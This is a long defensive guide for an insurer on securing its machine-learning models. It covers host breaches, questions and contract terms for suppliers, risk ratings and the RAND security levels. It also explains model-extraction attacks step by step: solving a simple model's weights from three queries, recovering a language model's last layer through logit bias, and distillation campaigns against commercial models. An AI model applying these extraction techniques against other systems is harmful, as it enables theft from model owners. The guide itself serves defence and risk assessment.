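Uber lost images of drivers' licences and the personal details in them when an attacker used Fireworks' own login to open a cloud storage environment that Uber had set up for the host's work. ITPro counted at least 16,236 affected drivers from filings in some American states, and Инк later put the figure at almost 150,000. Uber's account doesn't mention any models.

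Uber's alerts were on but didn't go off, because the attacker used valid credentials and data connections that the breach at the host had opened up. The alarm that the insurer planned for its own buckets has the same weakness. It goes off when an unexpected person or program reads a file, and Uber's attacker looked like an expected reader.

David, a security engineer, recommends limiting each supplier's key to particular networks. That would stop a thief who tries the key from his own computer, but not one who reads the files through the host's systems, as Uber's description suggests may have happened. Keeping less in the shared storage helps in both cases.

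Fireworks found the misuse of its credentials on 6 October, an attacker got into Uber's data on 7 October, and Fireworks told Uber on 9 October. Uber then cut its data connections. If both events were part of the same attack, which the companies haven't confirmed, telling Uber on 6 October might have prevented the theft.

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, heard much later. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) reports that Fireworks first contacted Notion on 2 November, when the exposed files seemed to be synthetic test data. The next morning, Notion disconnected from Fireworks and deleted its files there. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the files might include real customer records, and by 8 November Notion had a confirmed list.

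The list contained transcripts of users' conversations with Notion's AI, which Notion had sent to Fireworks to classify. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the transcripts came from fewer than 1 per cent of workspaces and that most couldn't be linked to a particular customer. This incident too involved a loss of data, with no report of lost weights.

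Notion's first notice came 27 days after the misuse of credentials and nine days after the attack on the development machines. The public accounts don't establish which breach exposed its files. If the later one did, Notion's data was on development machines, where a customer might not expect it.

### Questions to ask the host

David suggests asking what an AI supplier holds and what else it can reach. The table breaks this down into questions that a host can answer in writing.

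| Question | A good answer | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where do you keep our weights, including converted versions, temporary copies and backups? | A list of places and regions, with how long each copy lasts | "In our secure cloud" |
| Who can read them? | Named roles and programs; staff get access for a few hours after a colleague approves it, and we can see the log | "Authorised personnel only" |
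| Do your development or research machines hold customers' files? | "No", with the control that prevents it; or a list of what they hold and when it goes | "Our production platform is certified" |
| Which subcontractors could reach our files? | Names, what each one holds, and notice before a new one starts | A link to a list of company names |
| What separates us from other customers? | Virtual or dedicated machines, with the date and result of the last outside attempt to break through | "Every customer has a container" |
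| Who controls the encryption key? | We do, and the host explains what stops working if we withdraw it | "All data is encrypted" |
| Which of our keys do you store? | A list, with each key's purpose and last use | "Customers look after their own secrets" |
| How will you show that you've deleted our weights? | A written list of the deleted copies and the date when the last backup expires | "We delete everything when you close your account" |
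| How soon will you tell us about a breach? | Within 24 hours of suspecting one, with updates | "Promptly, once we have confirmed it" |

**Development machines** need a separate question because a host can answer the others truthfully while thinking only of its production systems. An engineer investigating why B runs slowly may copy it to a test machine and forget about the copy. The host may rent that machine from a different cloud company, as Fireworks did. An audit certificate helps only if the audit covered those machines, so the insurer should ask for the section of the audit report that lists the systems examined.

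**Encryption** protects a stolen disk, but the host's software decrypts the files for anyone who logs in with the right permissions, so an intruder with internal credentials may get readable weights. Even if the insurer controls the encryption key, the host needs to use it to load B, and an intruder on the running machine could copy the decrypted weights. Controlling the key does let the insurer see when the host uses it, and withdrawing the key makes the encrypted copies unreadable, including old backups.

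A host can protect stored keys more easily than weights because it doesn't need to load keys into a graphics processor. In 2024, Hugging Face found that an intruder might have read secrets belonging to users of Spaces, its service for hosting demonstrations. According to SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*, the company then put those secrets in a dedicated key management system and removed access tokens that belonged to whole organisations. A host that can describe similar measures has probably thought about the problem.

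A host can't fully prove that it has deleted a model's weights, because it can't show that no engineer has a copy. Its list of deleted copies should cover every region, since an option such as Microsoft's Global Training may put the weights in more than one.

### How soon a warning is useful

A thief can download B's release weights in minutes, so even a host that calls within the hour will probably be too late to prevent the theft. An early warning helps more with stolen keys. In two cases that Wiz traced, someone tested the keys after 30 minutes, but heavy use began only on the fourth day in one case and the seventh in the other. Infobae reports that the two cases together cost more than $100,000 at list prices. A warning within 24 hours would have given both companies time to replace their keys before the heavy use began.

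Hosts have a fair reason to wait before notifying customers, since early notices are often wrong. Notion's was wrong, and Fireworks' first bulletin left customers falsely reassured about their models for a month. But a host can send an early notice without guessing at the extent of the damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), about an intrusion in July, listed the internal datasets and credentials the intruder had reached and said the company was still working out whether customers were affected.

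If B's host reports "no evidence of access to models", the insurer should write "possibly copied, host investigating" in the register. It should also ask the host which logs it has checked and when it expects to finish investigating.

### What to put in the contract

A helpful email from the host's sales team may not bind the host to anything. For a model whose theft would do real harm, the insurer should try to get these terms into the contract:

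- The host names every subcontractor that can reach the weights, and gives 30 days' notice before adding one.
- It doesn't copy the weights to development machines without written permission.
- It reports a suspected breach within 24 hours, even if it doesn't yet know what the intruder took.
- After a breach, it supplies the names, sizes and fingerprints of the affected files, and the relevant access logs.
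- When the contract ends or the host closes, it returns or deletes all copies within 30 days and says when the last backup will expire.

A host could also close. Zeabur, one of the 14 platforms that Wiz counted, announced that it would shut down because of its breach. If its host did the same, an insurer that had deleted checkpoint 17 from its own storage would depend on a failing company to return its model.

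A host with thousands of customers may refuse to change its standard terms for one insurer. The insurer can still ask for written answers, which take the host little effort, and compare them with a competitor's. If no host offers good terms, the insurer has to decide whether the harm from a stolen copy justifies running the model on its own servers, which may be less secure than the host's.

### The questions applied to B and D

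B's host holds an exact copy of a model that anyone could run, so the insurer should ask it all nine questions. The insurer has some bargaining power, because it can move checkpoint 17 to another host if the answers are poor. It should test that move once before it needs to make it. Uber and Notion could disconnect quickly, but the staff who read B's summaries would have nothing to use until a replacement was running.

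The insurer can do some of the work without the host. It can send only the release weights, without the optimiser state or the other nineteen checkpoints. It can then delete the upload copy from the staging bucket and revoke the host's key to that bucket. It can also ask the host to keep prompt logs for days instead of months.

The insurer has fewer options with D, because it can't take the model elsewhere and D's supplier is probably a large company with fixed terms. But if D is stored as an adapter, a thief would also need the supplier's closed base model to run it. This protects against someone who finds only the adapter, but much less against an intruder who can reach both in the supplier's systems.

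A thief who steals the insurer's access key can query D through the insurer's account, at the insurer's expense, without having D's files. If the supplier allows it, the insurer should set a spending limit on the key and restrict its use to the company's network. The insurer should also replace the key on a schedule.

The insurer should also ask D's supplier what happens to the training examples after tuning. These examples contain the same kind of information a thief might try to extract from the model, in a form anyone can read. If the supplier no longer needs them, the insurer should delete them from the supplier's systems, along with any checkpoints the insurer doesn't use.

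The host's answers belong in the inventory. Suppose B's host replies that its engineers sometimes copy customers' models to a development machine to investigate faults, and that a copy of B has been there since August. That copy needs its own row, with the contract manager as owner, the host's engineers and the machine's cloud provider as readers, and a deletion date agreed with the host.

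## Judging whether a model can be copied through its interface

Even if the insurer deletes its old checkpoints and gets good answers from its host, someone could still copy models B, C and D by collecting their outputs, wherever the models run.

That doesn't make extraction likely. The likelihood depends on who can query the model, how many answers a useful copy would need, and whether the thief could get the same skill more cheaply elsewhere. Knowing what researchers and competitors have copied so far helps in estimating the number of answers.

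### Exact copies, substitutes and selected skills

A thief can calculate the weights of a very simple model from its answers, which gives him an exact copy. For a larger model, he usually has to settle for a substitute that has different weights but gives similar answers. If he wants only some of the model's skills, such as writing code, distillation suits him because he can choose which questions to ask.

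How well a copied model can replace the original depends on the inputs it has to handle. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) measured how often their copies agreed with the originals on realistic inputs and on random ones. After 1,112 queries to a small neural network, their copy agreed with it on 98 per cent of the realistic inputs and 94 per cent of the random ones. A competitor who wants to process ordinary claims would care about the figure for realistic inputs, but the figure for random inputs may be a better guide to how well a copy would serve a fraud ring, which writes unusual claims on purpose.

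### Solving for the weights of a simple model

Logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the sum into a probability. Suppose a fraud model much simpler than C used only two inputs: the claim amount in thousands of euros (*x₁*) and the number of earlier claims (*x₂*). Its score would be

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + *b*))

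The thief wants *w₁*, *w₂* and *b*. He can undo the last step of the calculation, because

ln(score / (1 − score)) = *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + *b*

Each answer therefore gives him one linear equation. He has three unknowns, so he needs three queries:

| Claim amount (*x₁*) | Earlier claims (*x₂*) | Score | ln(score / (1 − score)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.74% | −3.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 7.59% | −2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 11.92% | −2.0 |

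The first row gives *b* = −3. The second is 0.5 higher than the first, so *w₁* = 0.5, and the third is 1 higher than the first, so *w₂* = 1. The thief can now work out any score himself. For someone with one earlier claim, the score reaches 50 per cent at €4,000, so he would ask for less than that.

Rounding the scores to whole percentages barely helps in this example. The thief would see 5, 8 and 12 per cent, calculate weights of about 0.50 and 0.95, and still put the 50 per cent point within about €40 of the right amount.

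In general, a model of this type with *d* inputs takes *d* + 1 queries to copy, regardless of how much data it was trained on. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average for the models they tested, and 113 at most. They estimated the cost at under ten cents on Google's service at the time. They also copied models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's live services, using 650 to 4,013 queries for each. The copies matched the originals on every input tested.

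Neural networks were harder to copy. Copying one with 2,225 weights took 11,125 queries, or five per weight, and the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. At that rate, copying B's 8 billion weights would take 40 billion queries, and there is no reason to think the method would work on a language model.

An extracted model can also help reveal training data. In one experiment, researchers copied a face-recognition model with 41,216 queries, then used the copy to reconstruct recognisable faces of all forty people in its training data. Attacking the original directly would have taken around 800,000 queries.

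### Recovering one layer of a language model

Eight years later, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered exact information about language models that OpenAI was selling. A language model picks its next word by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. In the last step, it takes a list of *h* internal numbers, called the hidden vector, and multiplies it by a fixed table of weights *W*:

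scores = *W* · *g*(*p*)

Here *p* is the prompt, *g*(*p*) is the hidden vector that the rest of the model computes from it, and *W* has one row for each token and *h* columns. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*, so the few thousand numbers in *g*(*p*) may determine as many as 100,000 scores.

A toy model with a four-word vocabulary and a hidden size of two shows why this reveals *h*. Suppose the rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1). A prompt with the hidden vector (1, 2) produces the scores 1, 2, 3, 4, and one with (3, 1) produces 3, 1, 4, 7. A third prompt produces 4, 3, 7, 11, which is the sum of the first two lists. The scores for any other prompt are also a weighted sum of those two lists, so the attacker finds only two independent lists and can conclude that the hidden size is two.

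The number of independent lists is called the rank. Rounding errors in a real model make it slightly unclear, so the researchers looked for the point at which new queries added only noise. For an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, that point was almost exactly 2,048. The same calculation yields *W*, but scrambled by an unknown *h* × *h* table.

OpenAI showed customers only the probabilities of the top five tokens, not the full list of scores, but it let them raise or lower the score of any token they named, a setting called logit bias. The researchers pushed four tokens at a time into the top five, compared each with the token that would normally have come first, and subtracted the boost. Repeating this millions of times produced enough scores for the attack.

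| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were right. The researchers had its permission, and they didn't extract the last layer of the three newer models.

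Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to copy more than the last layer, and no immediate practical use for that layer. In a model of B's size with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, the last layer would hold about 410 million weights, or 5 per cent of the total, and the attack would not recover the rest. After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

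This result is not a major concern for the insurer. B's hidden size is already public in the base model's settings file. A thief who recovered D's last layer would mostly learn about the supplier's closed model, which is the supplier's concern. The insurer should still ask B's host whether the interface offers logit bias and token probabilities, since a host that runs open-weight models may never have had a reason to remove them. If B's application uses neither, the insurer can ask the host to switch them off.

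### Copying skills by distillation

A thief could distil B by fine-tuning his own model on B's summaries, just as the insurer fine-tuned B on summaries its staff had written. This doesn't require calculating any of B's weights, and the large copying campaigns that American companies reported in 2026 didn't require calculating weights either.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), included a chapter on distillation. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic later named seven companies and gave much larger volumes.

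| Company | When Anthropic reported it | Exchanges | Accounts | What the company was after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | – | Reasoning; grading of answers; safe replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | February | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Coding, use of software tools, computer vision |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | – | Coding, use of software tools |
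| Alibaba | September | Over 151 million, May to July | Over 3,500 | Written-out reasoning |
| Moonshot | September | Over 23 million, May to July | 5,380 for one ten-day operation | Written-out reasoning |
| DeepSeek | September | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | – | Answers to requests from its own users |
| Zhipu | September | Over 3.4 million, June and July | 273 for one ten-day operation | Written-out reasoning |

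A model's reasoning is valuable to a copier because it shows how the model reached an answer, which gives the copy more to learn from. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), the Alibaba accounts all used the same prompt to obtain Claude's reasoning, and Anthropic used that prompt to link them. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which let it train a model on Claude's judgement as well as Claude's text.

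Copiers can use real customers' requests as well as questions they invent. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers. Exame reports that some of the exchanges contained sensitive information about individuals and large companies, and that Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot had told its customers. An insurer that sends claims to a cheap hosted model therefore has reason to ask which company's model will process them.

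OpenAI made similar complaints to a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to Just Security, an American site on law and security policy, DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were collecting its models' outputs. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's letter of 12 February, which describes access through outside "routers" and resellers. OpenAI also said that the copiers had moved on from collecting reasoning to a longer process of generating examples, cleaning them and training the model to prefer the better answers.

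In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, also published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies and gives a total of billions of tokens in millions of exchanges. They list Google's Gemini models among the targets of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, along with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

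### How much of this outsiders can check

Anthropic can count the exchanges from its own logs, so its counts are probably accurate. It is harder for outsiders to check who was behind the accounts. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. A supplier would have this sort of evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and used the February announcement to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

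The agencies' advisory makes the accusation more credible, though the agencies may have relied partly on what the companies told them. Some of its details are also questionable. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and they date R1 to early 2025, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI didn't release until August 2025. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI gives away.

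The accounts of Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, are also hard to reconcile. The agencies say Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic says only one distillation case in its report involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. Infobae reports that Zhipu tried to distil Fable but gave up because the defences were too strong.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much the copying improved the copiers' models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company couldn't quantify them precisely. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't replied to Fox News by publication. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) says the disclosures don't show how far Chinese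 AI as a whole depends on distillation.

There is good evidence that competitors will collect millions of answers from the world's leading models to copy them. That evidence is a weak guide to whether anyone would do the same to an insurer's claims summariser. However, the method also works on a small scale, and making a small copy takes far fewer answers.

### Which defences help

Limits on queries are the obvious defence, and the OWASP AI Exchange recommends setting one for each user and another for all users together. The 2026 figures show why a limit per account isn't enough for a public service. At Alibaba's peak of almost 3 million exchanges a day, its 3,500 accounts sent an average of about 860 each. With a limit of 100 a day, it would have needed 30,000 accounts to keep up that volume. That would have been harder, but Anthropic found a single reseller running more than 20,000. Moonshot's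 ten-day operation sent about 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day from each, which is too few for any sensible limit to catch.

The insurer is in a much better position, because strangers can't open accounts on its claims system. If 200 employees use B and none of them needs more than 60 summaries a day, a daily limit of 100 per person would bother nobody. Someone who wanted 2,000 answers would need twenty days at that limit, which gives a manager time to notice. The host's interface needs its own limit, in case someone steals the access key.

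Hiding scores works well against methods that solve for weights. When Tramèr and colleagues used only the predicted category, without its probability, some attacks took up to 100 times as many queries, but they still produced copies that agreed with the original on over 99 per cent of inputs. Carlini and colleagues found that their attack was ten times cheaper when the interface offered both logit bias and probabilities, so a supplier can make it much harder by not allowing both in the same query. Neither measure does much against distillation, because the thief trains on the model's text output, which users need to see anyway.

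Suppliers also look for accounts that behave alike. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, which shows that detection can work in time. But MiniMax adapted easily during the campaign, moving nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Most of the published counts are in the millions of exchanges, so the copiers had already collected a lot by the time Anthropic stopped them. An insurer can use simpler signs, such as a new user who immediately reaches the daily limit, or a clerk who asks for summaries of claims outside his caseload.

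The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the copy learns less. They warn that copiers check the quality of what they collect, partly to detect such changes. Changing answers might suit a supplier with millions of accounts, but it would be a bad idea for the insurer, because a claims handler mistaken for a copier would get a wrong summary.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the owner can look for in a suspected copy. The OWASP AI Exchange includes watermarking among its controls for stolen models. Watermarking doesn't prevent copying, and it helps only if the owner can find the copy and test it. In distillation, the pattern also has to survive training on answers that the thief may have reworded or cleaned. A thief would probably run a copy of B privately, so watermarking B seems hardly worth the effort.

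Contract terms didn't stop the campaigns of 2026. Anthropic's terms already forbade the copying, and the company doesn't offer Claude in China. Terms are more useful against parties the insurer can name, such as a broker with access to B. They should forbid the broker from training models on B's answers and let the insurer cut off access if it suspects the broker of doing so.

They also apply to the insurer. An engineer may want to train B's successor on answers from D, because D writes better summaries. If D's supplier forbids this, the insurer would be the one extracting a model, and the supplier's detection systems might detect it. Someone should read the terms before the engineer starts.

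### A test for your own model

**Who can query the model, and what do they see?** The assessment should list the people and programs with access, including anyone who holds the host's access key or can read the logs of the model's questions and answers. It should also record whether each of them sees a probability, a category or only text, and whether they can make up inputs or have to use real cases.

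The insurer can measure how many answers a useful copy would need by copying the model itself. It could take B's summaries of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 claims, fine-tune the public base model on each set, and have claims handlers judge the copies' summaries of claims that were not in any of the sets. If there isn't time for that, the number of examples used in the original fine-tuning is a reasonable first guess.

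Including the base model, with a carefully written prompt, in the same test can help show whether someone could get the same skill more easily from a public model.

Suppose the claims handlers accept 90 of every 100 summaries by B, 78 by the base model and 88 by a copy trained on 2,000 of B's answers. Fine-tuning added 12 points, and the copy recovers 10 of them. A thief with the access key could collect the 2,000 answers in 33 minutes at one per second. If the base model had scored 89, a thief would have no reason to copy B, and the insurer would not need to test further.

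The insurer's results might look like this:

| | B: claims summariser | C: fraud classifier | D: tuned closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can query it? | Claims staff; anyone with the host's access key | Staff who see fraud scores; outsiders only by making claims | Users of the insurer's application; anyone with the access key |
| Answers for a useful copy | About 2,000 | Thousands with scores; perhaps a hundred times more without | Unknown; start from the number of training examples |
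| Cheaper alternative? | Usually: a rival can fine-tune on its own claims | None that shows this insurer's warning signs | Often: another strong model with a good prompt |
| Risk of extraction | Low | Low from outside, higher from staff | Low to moderate |

**B** is easy to copy, but few people would gain from it. A rival insurer already has old claims and summaries written by its own staff, and can train on those without breaking any rules. An outsider would need a supply of realistic claims to send. If they got B's questions and answers from the logs instead, the exposed claims would be a bigger concern for the insurer using B than the imitation.

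**C** has the most obvious thief, a fraud ring, but the ring has poor access to the model. When it submits a false claim, it learns only whether the insurer pays or asks questions, perhaps weeks later, and each attempt risks an investigation. At that pace it can't collect thousands of answers. It might still learn something useful from a few dozen, such as that claims below a certain amount go through quickly, so the fraud team should watch for groups of similar claims that differ in one detail.

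An employee is a more serious concern. If the claims product has a form for testing imaginary claims, a dishonest claims handler could change one field at a time and see how the score changes. The insurer should remove the form or restrict it to the fraud team. For other staff, it can replace the score with "refer" or "don't refer". It should also reject forms with missing fields, because Tramèr and colleagues used incomplete queries to work out the structure of decision trees. The insurer should repeat the test if it ever offers customers an instant decision online, since outsiders could then get answers in seconds.

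The risk to **D** depends on what it learned from fine-tuning. If it learned a house style, a competitor could get close to that style with a good prompt. If it learned the insurer's own rules for settling difficult claims, a model that a thief trained on its answers would learn some of those rules. The supplier will be watching for large-scale copying of its base model, but it may not notice a few thousand requests on the insurer's own key, so the insurer has to monitor that key itself.

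### Why a stolen checkpoint is worse

Someone who steals one of C's checkpoints doesn't need these queries. They have an exact copy of the model and can test a million versions of a false claim on it overnight.

Someone with an imitation of C can also run a million trials in private, but he can't trust the results as much. Suppose the imitation agrees with C on 98 per cent of ordinary claims. If he keeps rewording a false claim until the imitation passes it, he may have found a claim on which the imitation differs from C. He won't know until he submits it to the real C, and submitting it gives the insurer a chance to catch him.

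For B, the larger difference between an imitation and a stolen checkpoint is in the personal details each could reveal. An imitation learns only from the answers its maker has collected, so it can repeat a claimant's medical history only if one of those answers contained it. A stolen checkpoint may have memorised details that never appeared in any answer.

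## Rating the risk and choosing protection

The insurer now knows which files a thief could take and how someone could imitate its models, but it can't fix everything at once. Organizations usually set priorities by rating each risk's likelihood and impact, then spending first on the controls that remove the most risk for their cost. For model theft, the insurer will have to guess some of the most important numbers.

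### Estimating likelihood

The insurer can check its access rules, logs and inventory to see who has access to a file. It's harder to know whether any of those people, or an intruder, would want the file. It helps to ask whether they could get what they need without stealing it. A rival can legally train its own summariser, so it has little reason to steal B, but a fraud ring has no legal way to get C.

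Past incidents are only a limited guide to the risk. RAND cites a collection of more than 20,000 American data breaches, in over 11 per cent of which an organisation disclosed the information by accident. That is a reason to check storage settings early, but the insurer can't use it to estimate how often an organisation like itself has a breach, let alone one that involves a model.

The insurer can make its guess less arbitrary by separately estimating the number of serious attempts a year and the chance that each succeeds. If it expects five attempts and gives each a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent. Its logs may help it estimate the number of attempts. The chance of success is still a judgement, though a penetration test would improve the estimate.

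### Estimating impact

Valuing a stolen model at what it cost to build can overstate the loss, because the owner still has the model. The insurer would have to pay for B again only if the theft forced it to retrain, for example because it could no longer justify using a model that had memorised claimants' details. Otherwise, the cost of building B mainly measures how much a thief would save.

If thieves used C to get false claims past the insurer, the losses could far exceed C's development budget. For the most capable models, the main concern is misuse by someone who can run the model without its owner's restrictions. This concern hardly applies to B, since anyone can download a base model with nearly the same general abilities.

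| Input | What the insurer can look up | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Access rules, logs, inventory | Whether there are copies it hasn't found |
| Means and motive | What a legal substitute would cost | Whether anyone would bother |
| Past incidents | Its own records and published cases | How many thefts nobody noticed |
| Cost to rebuild | Invoices and timesheets | Whether a theft would force a rebuild |
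| Lost advantage | Test scores against the public base model | What a rival would gain from the difference |
| Easier evasion | The size of past false claims | How many more would get through |
| Misuse of a capable model | Whether an equally capable model is public | What a thief would do with it |

### An example with assumed figures

All the figures in this example are assumptions. Rebuilding B would take three engineers four months at $15,000 a month each, 1,000 hours of claims handlers' time at $65 an hour, and $8,000 of computing, for a total of $253,000. A fraud ring with a copy of C would get 200 extra false claims of $10,000 each past the insurer before the fraud team noticed, which would cost $2 million.

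Multiplying each loss by its yearly likelihood gives the expected loss:

| Chance of theft in a year | B: loss of $253,000 | C: loss of $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $12,650 | $100,000 |
| 0.5% | $1,265 | $10,000 |

If B and C are equally likely to be stolen, C ranks first by a wide margin. But if the chance of theft is 5 per cent for B and 0.5 per cent for C, B ranks first, with an expected loss of $12,650 against $10,000 for C. A tenfold error in one likelihood can therefore reverse the ranking, and the published evidence does not rule out an error that large.

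The reversal is plausible because B's copies are in several places, some of them readable by unknown people, while C is on servers that two of the insurer's own teams control. C's loss is 7.9 times B's, so C comes first unless B is more than 7.9 times as likely to be stolen. "Is B eight times as likely to be stolen as C?" is a better question for a meeting than "What is the exact chance of losing B?" because people who know the systems can at least discuss it sensibly.

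The insurer can also check whether each measure is worth buying at both ends of the likelihood range. Suppose that deleting B's old checkpoints takes a day's work, costs $600 and halves the chance of theft. The deletion is worth about $6,300 in the first year at the higher likelihood and $630 at the lower one, so the insurer should do it either way. A monitoring service for C at $40,000 a year would pay for itself at a likelihood of 5 per cent if it prevented at least 40 per cent of thefts, but at 0.5 per cent it would lose money even if it prevented all of them. The insurer should try cheaper measures on C first, or find out more about the likelihood before buying the service.

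I would keep the $12,650 out of any report to the board, where someone may take it for a forecast. In most years the insurer will lose nothing, and in a bad one it may lose a quarter of a million dollars. The figure also leaves out harm to the people whose claims B may have memorised, so the register should record that harm separately.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study, lets readers think about likelihood without percentages by deciding which attackers matter and then looking up what it takes to stop them. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from stolen passwords to armed break-ins. It also defines five levels of attacker and five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each security level includes the measures from the levels below it.

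The table combines the measures relevant to stored copies with the attackers' budgets. The budgets are those reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's July follow-up study.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Measures for stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Encryption; access only for relevant groups; a log of who opened the weights |
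| SL2 | A capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; keys in a key management system; logs that nobody can edit; regular searches for stray copies |
| SL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | A few central locations; no direct reading of the files; several people approve each full copy |
| SL4 | A state-backed team of 100 with a year and up to $10 million | Isolated storage; limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |
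| SL5 | A state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 people, years of work and up to $1 billion | Storage with no connection to any outside network, except for copies in production use |

The security levels are based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people and asked experts to score how feasible each attack was for each kind of attacker, then took a rough average of the scores. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. This disagreement is less of a problem for the insurer, which mostly needs the lower levels.

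The study names leftover training checkpoints as copies that may exist without anyone knowing. The insurer hasn't reached SL2, because it has a compressed copy of B on an engineer's laptop and had never searched for stray copies until recently.

The attackers' budgets also help in judging motive. A rational attacker wouldn't spend $1 million to steal a model that costs $253,000 to build. A fraud ring that expects $2 million from C might pay for a $10,000 operation, but bribing an employee could cost even less. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so C needs some SL3 measures, such as requiring two people to approve each copy.

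### How others have used the levels

Most later work covers the top of the scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2024 study's terminology and sets out a standard for data centres that the most capable states might attack. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people from AI companies, government, chip suppliers and elsewhere are working on a technical plan for the same level. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses the levels and recommends higher ones for models with more dangerous capabilities.

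The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading AI companies at roughly SL3. If that is right, even D's supplier may not be able to keep out a determined state, though a state is unlikely to target an insurer's tuned model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the framework from weights to algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. They list 44 ways to steal these insights, including overhearing conversations and glancing at a screen. Their levels add to the ones for weights, and they mainly recommend dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. They don't estimate the cost of a theft.

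The insurer's equivalent of frontier research is knowledge of C's main warning signs. A slide listing them could help a fraud ring nearly as much as a copy of the model, and it would be small enough to email. The study's experts also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials, wrong settings and former employees. One of the study's SL2-equivalent measures is a structured exit procedure, which might have caught the adapter that B's engineer left behind.

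### Where the framework doesn't fit an insurer

RAND wrote for companies whose models take up terabytes and could endanger the public if stolen. Both assumptions affect its advice.

One of the study's options for SL3 is a server that lets researchers work with the weights but limits outgoing data to, for example, 400 KB an hour. At that rate, stealing a model of 1 TB would take 285 years. B's release weights would take about four and a half years, its 4-bit version 14 months, and its 34 MB adapter three and a half days. The study also suggests that each approved researcher could have a monthly quota of 1 GB, enough to take the adapter 29 times.

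SL3 also requires that no third-party service have access to the weights. B runs at an outside host, so it can't meet that condition unless the insurer brings it in-house, where it might be less safe. The study does not cover the confidentiality of training data, although the main reason to worry about B being stolen is that it may have memorised insurance claims.

A sensible target for the insurer is therefore SL2 for its own copies of B and C, with a few SL3 measures for C and a separate check for personal data. The study describes its levels as a guide, not a compliance standard, so the insurer can choose among them.

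### Matching controls to the inventory

The costs below are rough assumptions for an organisation of the insurer's size.

| Control | Cost | What it does | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old checkpoints | A day or two | Removes nineteen of B's checkpoints, C's older versions and the pilot's files | Theft of the copies that remain, or use of those already taken |
| Separate storage accounts | About a week | Keeps a key or administrator for one project out of the others | Misuse by someone with proper access to the right account |
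| Short-lived credentials | One to three weeks, mostly to change scripts | Makes a key found in old code useless | A thief who uses the key before it expires, or controls the machine that requests new ones |
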